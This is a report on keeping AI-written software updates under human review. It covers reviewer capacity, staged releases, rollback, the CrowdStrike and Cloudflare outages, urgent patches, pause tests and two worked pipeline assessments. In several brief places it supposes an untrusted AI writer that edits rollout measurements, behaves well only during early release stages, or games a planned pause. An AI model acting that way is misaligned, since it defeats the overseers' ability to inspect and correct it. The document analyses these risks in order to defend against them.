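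Planted faults also give a rough estimate of how many faults reviewers miss in real releases. If reviewers find 80% of the planted faults and eight real ones, there were probably about ten real ones, of which they missed two. The estimate is too optimistic if real faults are harder to spot than planted ones. Anthropic runs its AI reviewer every day on a collection of past bugs and measures the effect of any change to its instructions, tools or model. Operators could test human reviewers in much the same way, though testing on past bugs gives little indication of whether reviewers would notice a kind of fault that nobody has caught yet.

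A reviewer who finds a fault may still be unable to refuse a release. In a survey of technology leaders by CloudBees (2026), a company that sells software-delivery tools, 46% held the chief technology officer or the head of engineering responsible for failures of AI-written code, and only 7% held the developer who shipped the change responsible. A reviewer who gets complaints about delays but isn't blamed for failures has good reason to approve. An operator can check what happened after each refusal, including whether a manager overruled it and whether the same change came back in smaller pieces. If there have been no refusals, the operator can have a reviewer refuse a sound, non-urgent release as a drill. If the organisation can't tolerate that delay, its reviewers aren't really able to refuse.

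None of these measures will detect a gradual change made through many approvals that are each reasonable. The regular comparison with a fully reviewed version is more likely to detect it, provided the comparison uses the same archived cases each time, counts changed decisions separately for different groups of people, and includes outcomes such as waiting time. In the insurer's case, a total for all patients could look stable while those with the most expensive treatment waited longer every month.

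### Reading the whole program

Reviewers who see only changes gradually lose their understanding of the whole program. If each release changes a random 10% of the lines, about 65% of the lines will have changed at least once after ten releases (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Reviewers may have approved every change even if no one has read the resulting program in full.

The Claude Code team accepts this loss. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team has a complete picture of the code. Engineers who need to understand a part of it ask Claude to explain it, which takes a few minutes. Willison quotes another programmer, Armin Ronacher, who thinks something valuable disappears when people no longer have to question each other before changing shared code: "This friction synchronizes people." Fast explanations may be worth that loss to a team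 that trusts its tools. But an operator who doesn't trust the AI that writes the code can't rely on that AI's explanation when deciding whether to approve it.

People should therefore read the whole running program at fixed intervals, and those readings need reviewer hours of their own. If the program has S lines and people read all of it every T weeks, the capacity condition becomes

L/v + S/(vT) ≤ H

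In the insurer's example, reading all 6,000 lines at 150 an hour takes 40 hours. Routine review uses two of the four weekly hours, so the other two allow a full reading every 20 weeks, or every ten releases. A full reading every five releases would require six hours a week, or four if the insurer had the writer cut the program to 3,000 lines. At 60,000 lines, the two spare hours would allow a full reading only about once every four years, and by then the first pages would be long out of date. An operator should set a maximum size for the program at the start, and consider how much closer each new feature would bring the program to that limit.

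The readers should include someone who did not approve the recent releases, and they should work from the specification and the code before they see the writer's comments. They ask what each part of the program is for and whether the specification requires it. They list all the data the program collects, every system it connects to, and every decision people now base on its output. Then they read the releases since the last full inspection in order, looking for changes that became useful only because of later ones.

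At the insurer, a reader of the specification would find no mention of the treatment codes or of the full checks that two of them trigger. The next step would be to look up which patients have those two codes and how long those patients have been waiting.

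## Releasing in stages, reverting and handling urgent updates

A release can pass a careful review and still fail in use, so operators often start it on a small share of the work. The insurer might give a new rule 1% of claims for a few days, then 10%, then all of them, while the previous version decides the rest. If something goes wrong, the insurer reverts to the previous version. Reverting supports the fourth part of the safety property, that a person can reverse any release at tolerable cost, but only if the previous version still works when the insurer needs it.

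### Starting with a small share

Releasing in stages limits how many people a fault reaches, if somebody is watching and the fault shows up before the next stage begins. It doesn't make a fault less likely, as Brooker (2022) points out on his engineering blog.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company, whose network carries traffic for websites around the world, releases software in stages. Before each release, the team in charge decides which measurements will count as failure, how the release will spread, and what happens if it fails. The release goes first to Cloudflare's own employees and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those who don't pay. If a measurement goes wrong at any stage, the system can restore the previous version without waiting for a person.

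A machine can do this without violating the safety property, because the version it restores has already passed inspection. If it wrote a quick repair instead, it would put an uninspected program into use. The AI that writes the software must not be able to edit the measurements, or it could keep a bad release running. Its programs also shouldn't receive any sign of which stage they are in, or they could behave well for the first 1% and differently afterwards.

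Early stages mainly catch faults that are common and obvious. Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day and a new rule wrongly denies one claim in 200. If the insurer applies the rule to 1% of claims, or 10 a day, it would need about 60 days for a 95% chance of even one wrong denial. At 10% of claims, it would need about six days. Somebody would also have to notice the wrong denial, since it wouldn't trigger an automatic halt that only counts crashes.

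Staging also does not make an overly broad program acceptable. A program that could deny 50 patients a day was too broad for any update interval, because staff could correct only 100 denials and needed five days to reverse a release. At a 10% share it can deny five a day, so it could run for 15 days, but at full release it is as broad as before.

### When the previous version no longer works

*Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, reports that the most common obstacle to reverting to an earlier version is a change in how programs store or exchange data. If a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version can't read them. Even a changed number can cause a problem, as when two servers are set to signal each other every five seconds and a release changes the interval to ten. A server still running the old version will then treat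 an updated one as failed and cut the connection.

The insurer could run into this with its treatment codes. Suppose the March release stores the reason for a failed treatment as a code, where the old program expects words. After a week, the old program wouldn't be able to read that week's claims. Amazon's engineers would split the change into two releases. The first can read both forms but still writes words. The second starts writing codes a few days later, once every copy of the program has been checked. The insurer can undo the second release because the first can read codes, but it can't go back to the old program.

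Amazon also rehearses reverting an update. On a copy of the live system, engineers install the new version on half the servers, then on all of them, and then revert to the old version, with simulated traffic running throughout. An operator who does the same learns how many days a reversal takes, which is one of the factors that limit how long a release may run.

Reverting can also fail for other reasons. If the insurer discovers a fault after three months of fortnightly releases, the last version without it is about six releases old, and the systems around it have changed since. Reverting past a release that fixed a security hole also reopens the hole.

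Reverting a change quickly does not undo the damage it has already done. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up task that should have removed only the blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted on Cloudflare's network. Its request contained an empty value, so the server returned every block, and the task started deleting them at 17:56. By the time an engineer stopped it at 18:46, about 1,100 blocks were offline, a quarter of those that customers had brought to the network. Repairs took until 23:03, partly because some 300 blocks had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services.

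Cloudflare now plans to save snapshots of working states and to halt any process that changes too much too quickly. The insurer could build a similar limit, such as a daily cap on denials, outside the program so that it applies to every release, whatever the code does.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), updates reached customers by two routes. The company put program code through automated and manual tests, then released it to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company classed threat-detection content, which defines the suspicious behaviour the program looks for, as configuration data rather than code, and released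 it faster and without stages.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a content update that crashed Windows machines, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The withdrawal protected only machines that had not yet received the update. Microsoft published instructions for repairing the others by hand, and ten days after the release about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again.

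CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a detection template, introduced in February, that defined 21 input fields when the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while the 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts anything, because the program never tried to read a 21st value. The July update gave that field something specific to match, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

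Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the program | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests of the template | The test data had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test in March | The test content didn't trigger the fault |
| Automatic check of each update | It assumed that the program supplied 21 values |
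| Four earlier updates in live use | None of them used the 21st field |
| The running program | It didn't check the length of the list before reading from it |

CrowdStrike lists earlier successful updates among its reasons for trusting its July update. But those earlier updates had never used the faulty part, so their success was no evidence that it worked.

CrowdStrike corrected the count, added the missing length check, and began testing every field with non-wildcard values. It also started releasing content in stages, with a waiting period at each, and let customers choose when and where to install it. Staging would probably have helped more than any single new check, because the machines crashed soon after receiving the update, so an early stage would have revealed the problem even if nobody had foreseen its cause. If the update had gone first to 1% of the machines it eventually hit,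 it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score visits to its customers' websites for signs that they come from bots. The model relies on a file listing the features to consider. Cloudflare regenerated this file with a database query every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, so that the model could keep up with new bots.

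On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on that database. The query then included a second set of tables and listed features more than once (Cloudflare, 2025). The model used about 60 features, and the program that read the file had room for 200. The new file went over that limit, so the program stopped with an error instead of carrying on with the old file.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
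|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' websites start to show errors |
| 11:31 | An automatic test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | A workaround reduces the damage to two services |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the cause and work on restoring an old one |
| 14:24 | They stop generating new files, and a test of the old one succeeds |
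| 14:30 | Most traffic flows normally |
| 17:06 | All services have recovered |

Engineers took about two hours to identify the file, partly because of the five-minute cycle. The permission change was spreading gradually through the database, so the query sometimes still produced a good file. The network kept recovering and failing again, and they suspected an attack. Rapid releases had made it harder to tell which change was responsible.

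Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but every visitor got a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people. An automatic halt that counted error messages would not have triggered.

Cloudflare promised to check its own generated files as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches for turning features off across the network. On December 5, before it had finished this work, another change sent by the fast route caused an outage. The company was releasing protection against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The main change went out in stages, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle it, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. The off switch had worked many times, but nobody had used it on that kind of rule,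 and it triggered a fault that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the company's traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

By May 2026, Cloudflare had moved most configuration changes to gradual release with automatic reverting. A program that can't read a new file now keeps using the old one where possible. Updates released in stages can still be frequent: in one week, the company triggered more than 50 deployments of one system, each spreading in waves.

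### Settings that act like code

Engineers at CrowdStrike developed the detection content that caused its crash, and an ordinary database query produced the file that caused Cloudflare's November outage. Neither case involved an AI writer, so they provide no evidence about how often AI-written releases fail. But they do show that a file the company treats as data can change a program's behaviour as much as new code can, and that an exemption from the usual checks can persist because the exempt route is useful.

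If the insurer inspects only code and keeps its body mass index limit in a separate settings file that the AI is allowed to edit, the AI can change who gets the drug without anyone reviewing the change. In their guidance, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners ask software makers to test all code *and* configuration changes in defined phases.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* objects that releasing configuration in stages is a lot of work, slows development, and doesn't make much sense for smaller companies. That is reasonable advice for a small company that trusts its programmers. An operator who doesn't trust the writer can close the fast route for configuration changes and treat every change to a setting as a release, which takes less work than building a second staging system.

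### Hurried patches in November 2026

Security patches put the most pressure on these checks, and AI has made such patches much more common. *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026), an opinion piece in Observer, says that Microsoft's monthly security release fixed 1,235 flaws in November 2026, up from 63 a year earlier. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the wider increase in published flaws to AI.

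That month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several other organisations within about a week. In another, the National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified information. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, links the agency's outage directly to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that organisations were patching flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a language behind many websites. He said that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards, and that this had happened at the agency.

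The other cases are weaker evidence. The government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, and said AI agents were not the cause. The agency said its outage happened during routine maintenance. So one case of harm that month was officially attributed to patching, and there is a plausible explanation for why there may be more.

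The operator can do harm by installing a patch too soon or too late. Suppose that three days of testing would lower the chance of a patch breaking the system from 5% to 1%, and that a breakdown does 200 units of harm. Testing then prevents 8 units of harm on average. If attackers have a 0.2% chance each day of exploiting the flaw and a break-in does 1,000 units of harm, the delay adds 6 units on average, so testing is slightly better. If their chance is 1% a day, the delay adds 30 units and the operator should install the patch at once. In practice, as Observer points out, nobody can weigh these risks precisely.

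An operator can often avoid the choice by turning off the vulnerable part while people test the patch, but only if somebody has prepared for this. The risk of a break-in then falls sharply, and the loss is whatever the missing function was worth for three days.

### A procedure for urgent releases

An urgent release gets the least inspection at a time when mistakes are easy to make. The operator should therefore set the procedure for urgent releases in advance, and a person rather than the AI that rewrites the software should decide when to use it.

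Suppose a regulator recalls one of the insurer's approved drugs on a Friday evening. The program must stop approving it before Monday.

1. **Try a prepared fallback first.** The insurer could have a switch for each drug that sends its claims to staff. People inspected the switch months ago, so using it requires no new code. Cloudflare's experience in December is a reason to test each switch on every kind of rule it might have to turn off.
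2. **If new code is necessary, let it only narrow what the program does by itself.** An urgent release may send more claims to a person. It may not approve new kinds of claim, collect new data or connect to another system. It may not deny more claims either, since a stricter rule can harm patients just as a looser one can. Even so, it starts with a small share of claims if there is time.
3. **Make it expire automatically.** After three days, say, a timer that the writer can't change turns the release off and sends the affected claims to staff. It shouldn't restore the version that caused the emergency. A person may extend the release once, because unlimited extensions would make it permanent.
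4. **Inspect it afterwards as if it were new.** Within those three days, a reviewer compares it with the last fully inspected version and either approves it through the normal process or lets it expire. Nothing else may build on it in the meantime.

The people who use this procedure also need access to it when other systems are down. During Cloudflare's outages, security controls kept engineers from tools they needed, and some customers couldn't log in because the login page depended on a service that had failed. Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 key services and rehearsed it with more than 200 staff. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends preparing a "Big Red Button", a simple action that reverts a harmful change.

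Under this procedure, some patients will wait if every claim for a popular drug goes to staff over a weekend. The procedure also works only while emergencies are rare. If ten of the insurer's 25 releases in a year are urgent, urgent releases have become routine, and the insurer should narrow the program or hire more reviewers. Software that faces opponents may need quick updates every day, so its operator is better off agreeing on a permitted range beforehand and releasing within it in stages.

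### Stopping the writer on purpose

A reviewer can refuse a release only if the service can work adequately without it. The operator can test this by stopping the writer for a set period, leaving the current software running, and measuring what is lost.

Google has run a similar exercise on its own systems. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a group of servers that the company provided only for testing. The servers worked so reliably that other teams began to build important services on them, and a few hours of downtime then caused widespread trouble. Now, once a quarter, the owners give a warning and then block nearly all use of the servers for several hours, or until a major problem appears. They can lift the block quickly. Afterwards they know which services depend on the servers and help move those services elsewhere.

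For an AI pipeline, the pause should last at least as long as the delay a real refusal would cause. If correcting and rereading a refused release usually takes two weeks, the insurer should stop the writer for at least two weeks after the next release was due. Meanwhile, staff may use the prepared fallbacks and make changes by hand. The insurer records how much worse the program's decisions become, how many requests for changes pile up, and how long staff need to make a simple correction by hand. It should decide in advance how large a loss would end the test early.

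The drift rate can be used to predict how long the software will last without the writer, and the test result can be compared with that prediction. If the program's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week and the insurer can accept an increase of one percentage point, the software should last ten weeks. If managers call off the test after ten days, drift is probably not the reason. Perhaps nobody on the staff can change the code any more, or other departments have promised features that only the writer can deliver in time.

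Outages at AI companies are shorter, unplanned tests. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) reports that many users couldn't start new sessions with its programming agent on September 29. Most services recovered within an hour. IBTimes UK's *Another Claude Outage Hits Anthropic* (2026) cites a tracking service that counted 155 reported Claude outages from January to July, many of them minor, and describes stalled development and paused code reviews. An hour's interruption is too short to reveal much about a program that changes every two weeks, but it can show whether a single supplier's failure stops both the writer and the AI reviewers.

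Operators should measure what they lose by stopping the AI, because their intuition may be wrong even about whether there is a loss. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which less experienced programmers produced more and better work when ChatGPT was unavailable. That research covered individual programmers and an older system, so it doesn't predict what a company would lose by stopping an AI that now writes most of its software.

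A pause can also understate dependence if the writer knows it is coming and prepares an unusually durable release. To prevent this, the operator can warn staff but leave the date out of anything the writer reads. Where stopping all updates would be dangerous, as with a malware detector, the operator can freeze the software on a small share of machines that have other protection and compare them with the rest. This comparison measures how quickly the software gets worse without updates, but it doesn't test whether people can maintain it.

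If the service can't tolerate the pause, reviewers have little power to refuse an update, even if the approval rules allow it. A second writer from another company would help if the first broke down or lost the operator's trust, but reviewers still couldn't refuse both. To make refusal possible again, the insurer needs staff who can change the program themselves, or a program simple enough that people can handle claims while the old version is switched off.

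## A worked assessment of two pipelines

An AI writes the program that controls an office building's heating. A payments company uses a similar AI to write 40 fraud filters, one for each country it serves, and wants it to rewrite all of them every night. Both kinds of program are short and readable. The figures for these pipelines are illustrative unless a source is named.

In both cases a release costs 11 units, 1 for writing and 10 for review. The daily loss from drift grows by k = 0.001 units a day for the heating controller and by k = 1 for each fraud filter. The square-root formula gives the best interval, and the lowest daily cost is √(2ck):

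| | Heating controller | One fraud filter |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval with review | 148 days | 4.7 days |
| Best interval without review | 45 days | 1.4 days |
| Daily cost with review | 0.15 | 4.7 |
| Daily cost without review | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| Daily cost of sign-off | 0.10 | 3.3 |

The cost of sign-off grows with the square root of the drift, k, so a thousand times more drift makes sign-off only about 32 times as expensive. For a fraud filter, half of the 3.3 units comes from more expensive releases and half from fraud that gets through because the filters are older.

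### How realistic the drift rates are

Heating controls seem to drift slowly. In *A Follow-up Study on the Persistence of Savings*, Claridge and Toole (2007) returned to ten university buildings in Texas where engineers had retuned the controls about eight years earlier. Across all ten, hot-water savings had fallen only from 66.4% to 60.6%, but two of the buildings had been retuned again in the meantime. In the other eight, savings fell from 54.4% to 40.5%, so hot-water use rose from 45.6% to 59.5% of its original level, or roughly 4% a year. At that rate, k = 0.001 fits a building that spends about nine units a day on heating.

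The results are preliminary, and several meters had become unreliable. Most of the loss in the first four years came from mechanical faults in two buildings, which no new program would have repaired.

The evidence on fraud is mixed. Monzo's *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform* describes the bank continuously shipping new controls, and Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* reports that the payments company Stripe trains and evaluates new models daily. Both describe what the companies chose to do, but neither measures drift. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) come closer to measuring it in *SR-Fraud*, using nine weeks of payments from a live system at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. A standard model caught about four percentage points more of the fraud when they retrained it periodically than when they left it unchanged.

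Two other results suggest slower drift. In *Patching the Blind Spots*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write readable rules to correct a frozen fraud detector at eBay. They fitted the rules to one month of data and then froze them too. Over the next seven months, the rules raised the detector's precision at the same share of fraud caught, by 5.6 points overall and 8.8 in the last month. But the detector may have deteriorated both with and without the rules, and fraudsters could not react to the rules because eBay had not deployed them. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found that 190 of 428 features in a public dataset of card payments had shifted over time, but the shift did not consistently worsen a model's results.

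So k = 1 is a pessimistic assumption for a fraud filter, chosen to put sign-off under pressure.

### The heating controller

*Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (Shieh and Fu, 2026) describes a real program of this kind. It is a single Python file that runs the heating and cooling of simulated offices, and AI assistants wrote most of the code for the experiments. Shieh and Fu entered it in a competition whose organisers supply four ordinary hand-written controllers. According to *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), none of the four is best everywhere, which is some reason to have a writer adapt the program to its building.

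Shieh and Fu's controller models each room with six coefficients, which it revises every five minutes from sensor readings, so the program keeps changing after release. Freezing the coefficients worsened a combined score for comfort, energy and carbon by 1.9 to 8.1% over 30 days, even though the frozen version could still correct for short disturbances. Freezing did much more harm in a second simulator, because the starting coefficients didn't suit the new building. During a typical heating period there, the frozen controller used 39% more energy than the full one and caused 2.5 times the discomfort. The owner should therefore let the program learn under supervision for a few weeks, have an engineer inspect the coefficients, and then freeze them.

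The owner can test whether the pipeline is an agent by running it in two simulated buildings. Lowering the temperature at night saves energy in one building but wastes it in the other, where staff bring in electric heaters on cold mornings. If the AI that writes the software sees the energy bills and its releases come to differ between the buildings, the pipeline is an agent with regard to energy use. The pipeline would probably meet this test. But it gets only about 12 releases in five years, and at 300 changed lines each, an engineer could read all of them side by side in 18 hours.

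Two measures carry over. Each release can start with a fresh copy of the writer, which is given the sensor records but not the energy bills. The engineer reads the bills and changes the specification if necessary. This adds little work because there are so few releases.

The engineer who signs off the changes should read every one, because tests alone would miss too much. Shieh and Fu tuned their constants with an automatic search, and the new constants improved all 18 scenarios in one set of buildings but made the overall score 4% worse in a harder set, mainly because of one building in extreme cold. The competition's simulator also billed boiler gas incorrectly, so a controller could get some of its heat free by setting the hot water below the temperature of the tank. An earlier variant that did this scored 22% better. A reviewer could easily read that setting, but would have to know about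 the billing error to see why it was there.

The score also left out the temperature of empty buildings. In the coldest scenario, one room fell to −30.3 °C. Adding a target of 5 °C for empty rooms worsened the score by 7.7% in cold weather, and in the coldest scenario a room still fell to 1.6 °C. Burst pipes are expensive to repair, so the building needs a separate frost thermostat that the program can't override.

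The remaining harm is mostly wasted heat. Suppose a limit outside the program caps the waste at 2 units a day, and reversing a release takes two days. A release could then waste at most 2 × (148 + 2) = 300 units, or about a month's heating, which this owner can afford.

**Pause test.** If the writer stopped for a year, the daily loss would reach 0.37 units, about 4% of the heating bill. The engineer can refuse any release and lose little. She could also reject the AI's program entirely, since a tuned controller that Fu built from the industry's standard rules scored only 4 to 20% worse than the submitted one.

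The heating pipeline passes. Sign-off costs about 1% of the heating bill, and there is no good reason to give it up.

### Rewriting 40 fraud filters every night

If each filter's nightly release changes 300 lines, the 40 filters produce 12,000 changed lines a night. At 200 lines an hour, reading them takes 60 hours a night, or 420 hours a week. That requires between ten and eleven full-time people, or 21 if they keep half their hours free to avoid a queue.

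Nightly rewriting is a poor choice even for a company that can hire reviewers, because it makes financial sense only without review. With review, it costs 11 + 0.5 = 11.5 units a day for each filter, compared with 4.7 at the best interval. Without review, it costs 1.5, close to the minimum of 1.4.

Releasing nightly also gains less speed than it seems to. A company often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it, and Tan and colleagues allow two weeks for this. The newest confirmed cases behind a filter are therefore 14.5 days old on average with nightly releases and 16.3 days old with releases every 4.7 days. In their test, 206 of the 235 frauds in the eighth week belonged to a single burst, which the weekly rules could not have learned from in time. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history caught 38 percentage points more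 of the burst than the unchanged standard model did. But the language model judges live payments itself and nobody can read it, so using it would drop the requirement that only inspected programs act.

The company could reduce the reading in several ways:

| Arrangement for 40 filters | Hours of reading a week |
|---|---|
| 300 changed lines every night | 420 |
| 300 changed lines every 4.7 days | 89 |
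| 300 changed lines every week | 60 |
| 30 changed lines every night | 42, plus the time to open 280 separate changes |
| Only thresholds and lists change at night, and a person checks each filter weekly for 15 minutes | 10 |

Weekly releases raise the daily cost of a filter only slightly, from 4.7 to 5.1. They reduce reading time only if the writer doesn't save up edits between releases, because seven nights of 300 lines would bring the total back to 420 hours.

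Smaller changes help until the fixed work of each review takes up most of the time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to recall what a filter does, recall alone takes 47 hours for 280 changes. A limit on the number of new rules works better. Tan and colleagues use a fixed checking program that admits at most five new blocking rules a week. With the same limit for each filter, the company would have at most 200 new rules a week, and a person could read them all in ten hours at three minutes each.

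**A permitted range** for thresholds and lists allows nightly updates with the least human review, but a single list entry can block every customer of a bank, so the range has to limit the effects of edits as well as their kind. Suppose each filter handles 20,000 payments a day. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the company wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, which would be about 20 a day here. The range might let a filter block at most 50 more payments a day than the last version a person inspected, and send any others to staff. Suppose also that staff can put right 400 wrongly blocked payments per filter, and that reversing a release takes a day. If a person inspects each filter weekly, a faulty version could run for seven days before inspection and one more during the reversal, wrongly blocking up to 50 × (7 + 1) = 400 extra payments. Inspections must therefore happen at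 least once a week.

The best arrangement combines the last two. Thresholds and lists change nightly within the range, while new rules take effect only after a weekly reading. This takes 20 hours a week, half of one person's time, and leaves the other half for difficult cases.

### Whether the revised fraud pipeline is safe enough

The fraud pipeline will almost certainly pass a test of agency based on fraud losses, since its job is to respond to them. Testing it on the payments it blocks would be more useful. Nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was honest, so a rule that blocks every new customer in one town produces no evidence that it is wrong. The company can build one sandbox in which blocked customers complain and the writer receives the complaints, and another in which they leave without complaining. If releases block more people in the second sandbox, the pipeline is taking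 advantage of the lack of evidence about its mistakes.

Rules and list entries carry over and accumulate, and so do gaps in the evidence. These gaps can make an updated detector worse. On one dataset, which contained only payments that earlier filters had approved, Qu and colleagues found that fully retraining the detector lowered its precision by 42 points at the same share of fraud caught. Even a cautious update lowered it by 3 points. eBay approves a small group of payments regardless of their scores so that it can test on fairer data.

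This company could do the same with 1% of payments, or 200 a day for each filter. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, as at Stripe, that group would contain one fraud every five days. At Monzo's rate of about one in 10,000 (InfoQ, 2025), it would contain one every 50 days. The company would need to pool the results from all 40 filters to learn much. List entries should also expire, so that an old block doesn't last just because nobody can test it.

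The writer doesn't need to choose when to release a new version. Dasari compared fixed schedules with retraining triggered by alarms, using simple models that didn't change between releases. Fixed schedules did better when the data changed suddenly or gradually, but alarms did better when old patterns kept returning. On the card payment data, one alarm method used up its retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

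A fraud analyst approves each new rule, and the company's head of risk approves the range. Tan and colleagues make human review of new rules optional, but it has to be compulsory here because a rule can introduce a new reason for refusing someone's payment.

**Pause test.** Suppose the company stops the writer for two weeks after a rewrite was due. With k = 1, the daily loss for each filter climbs to 18.7 units, and the pause adds about 98 units of loss per filter compared with normal operation, or about 3,900 units across all 40 filters. The company should start by pausing rewrites for two filters while analysts edit their lists by hand. Refusing a single rule is much easier than pausing the writer. In both the Coinbase and eBay designs, switching off all the added rules restores the original system exactly.

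| Part of the safety property | Heating controller | Filters rewritten nightly | Filters with nightly settings and weekly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only inspected programs act | Yes, once the coefficients are frozen | Only if more than ten people read full time | People inspect the rules, but a machine checks the settings |
| They stay fixed until the next inspection | Yes | Yes, but nobody may read the replacement | The rules do, and the settings move within the range |
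| The writer acts only through them | Yes, if it has no access to the building's network | Yes, if it can't reach live payments | Yes, if it can't edit the live lists or the range |
| A person can refuse or reverse a release at tolerable cost | Yes | No, because reviewers can't keep up | Yes for a rule, but a long pause is expensive |

Nightly rewriting fails the assessment. The revised pipeline is acceptable as long as the cap on blocked payments works and someone reads the settings every week. It keeps less of the safety property than the heating pipeline, because it can run for up to a week on settings that no person has read.

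### What would reverse these verdicts

| Changed assumption | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Heating: k = 0.05 | Best interval 21 days, about 17 reviews a year | Still passes |
| Heating: no separate frost thermostat | One release could burst the pipes | Fails |
| Heating: coefficients keep changing in use | Release is no longer fixed | Fails, unless the engineer approves strict limits for them |
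| Fraud: k = 0.01 | Best interval 47 days, 9 hours of reading a week | Passes with every line read |
| Fraud: k = 10 | Best interval 1.5 days, sign-off costs 10.4 a day per filter | Depends almost entirely on the permitted range |
| Fraud: 4 filters instead of 40 | 42 hours of reading a week for nightly rewrites | Two people could read everything, at more than twice the lowest cost |
| Fraud: no cap on blocked payments | One list entry could block thousands of people a day | Fails |

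The higher heating figure comes from *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020). Over 31 weeks, a learned controller that was never updated used 55% more heating energy than the building's old rules, while a regularly updated one used 7% less. If that gap opened steadily, k would be about 0.05 for a building that spends nine units a day. The program that drifted was a learned policy rather than a set of readable rules, so the figure may be much too high for this controller. Even so, an engineer could manage 17 reviews a year.

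The cost of a release, c, matters less than k. *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI reduced the expert effort of writing building-control modules by 40 to 60%, with people still checking the results, a much smaller saving than the example assumes. If people would need 110 units to write and review a release and AI halves this, c is 55 and the best heating interval is 332 days. If faults that every check misses raise c to 111, as in the earlier example, the best interval for a fraud filter rises from 4.7 days to 15.

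The fraud verdict depends most on k, which the company can measure by leaving one filter unchanged for 30 days after a release, then waiting two more weeks for disputes to arrive. If k is 1, this experiment would cost about 450 units in missed fraud. If k is 0.01, it would cost less than 5, and the company could have a person read every line of every filter, which would take nine hours a week.
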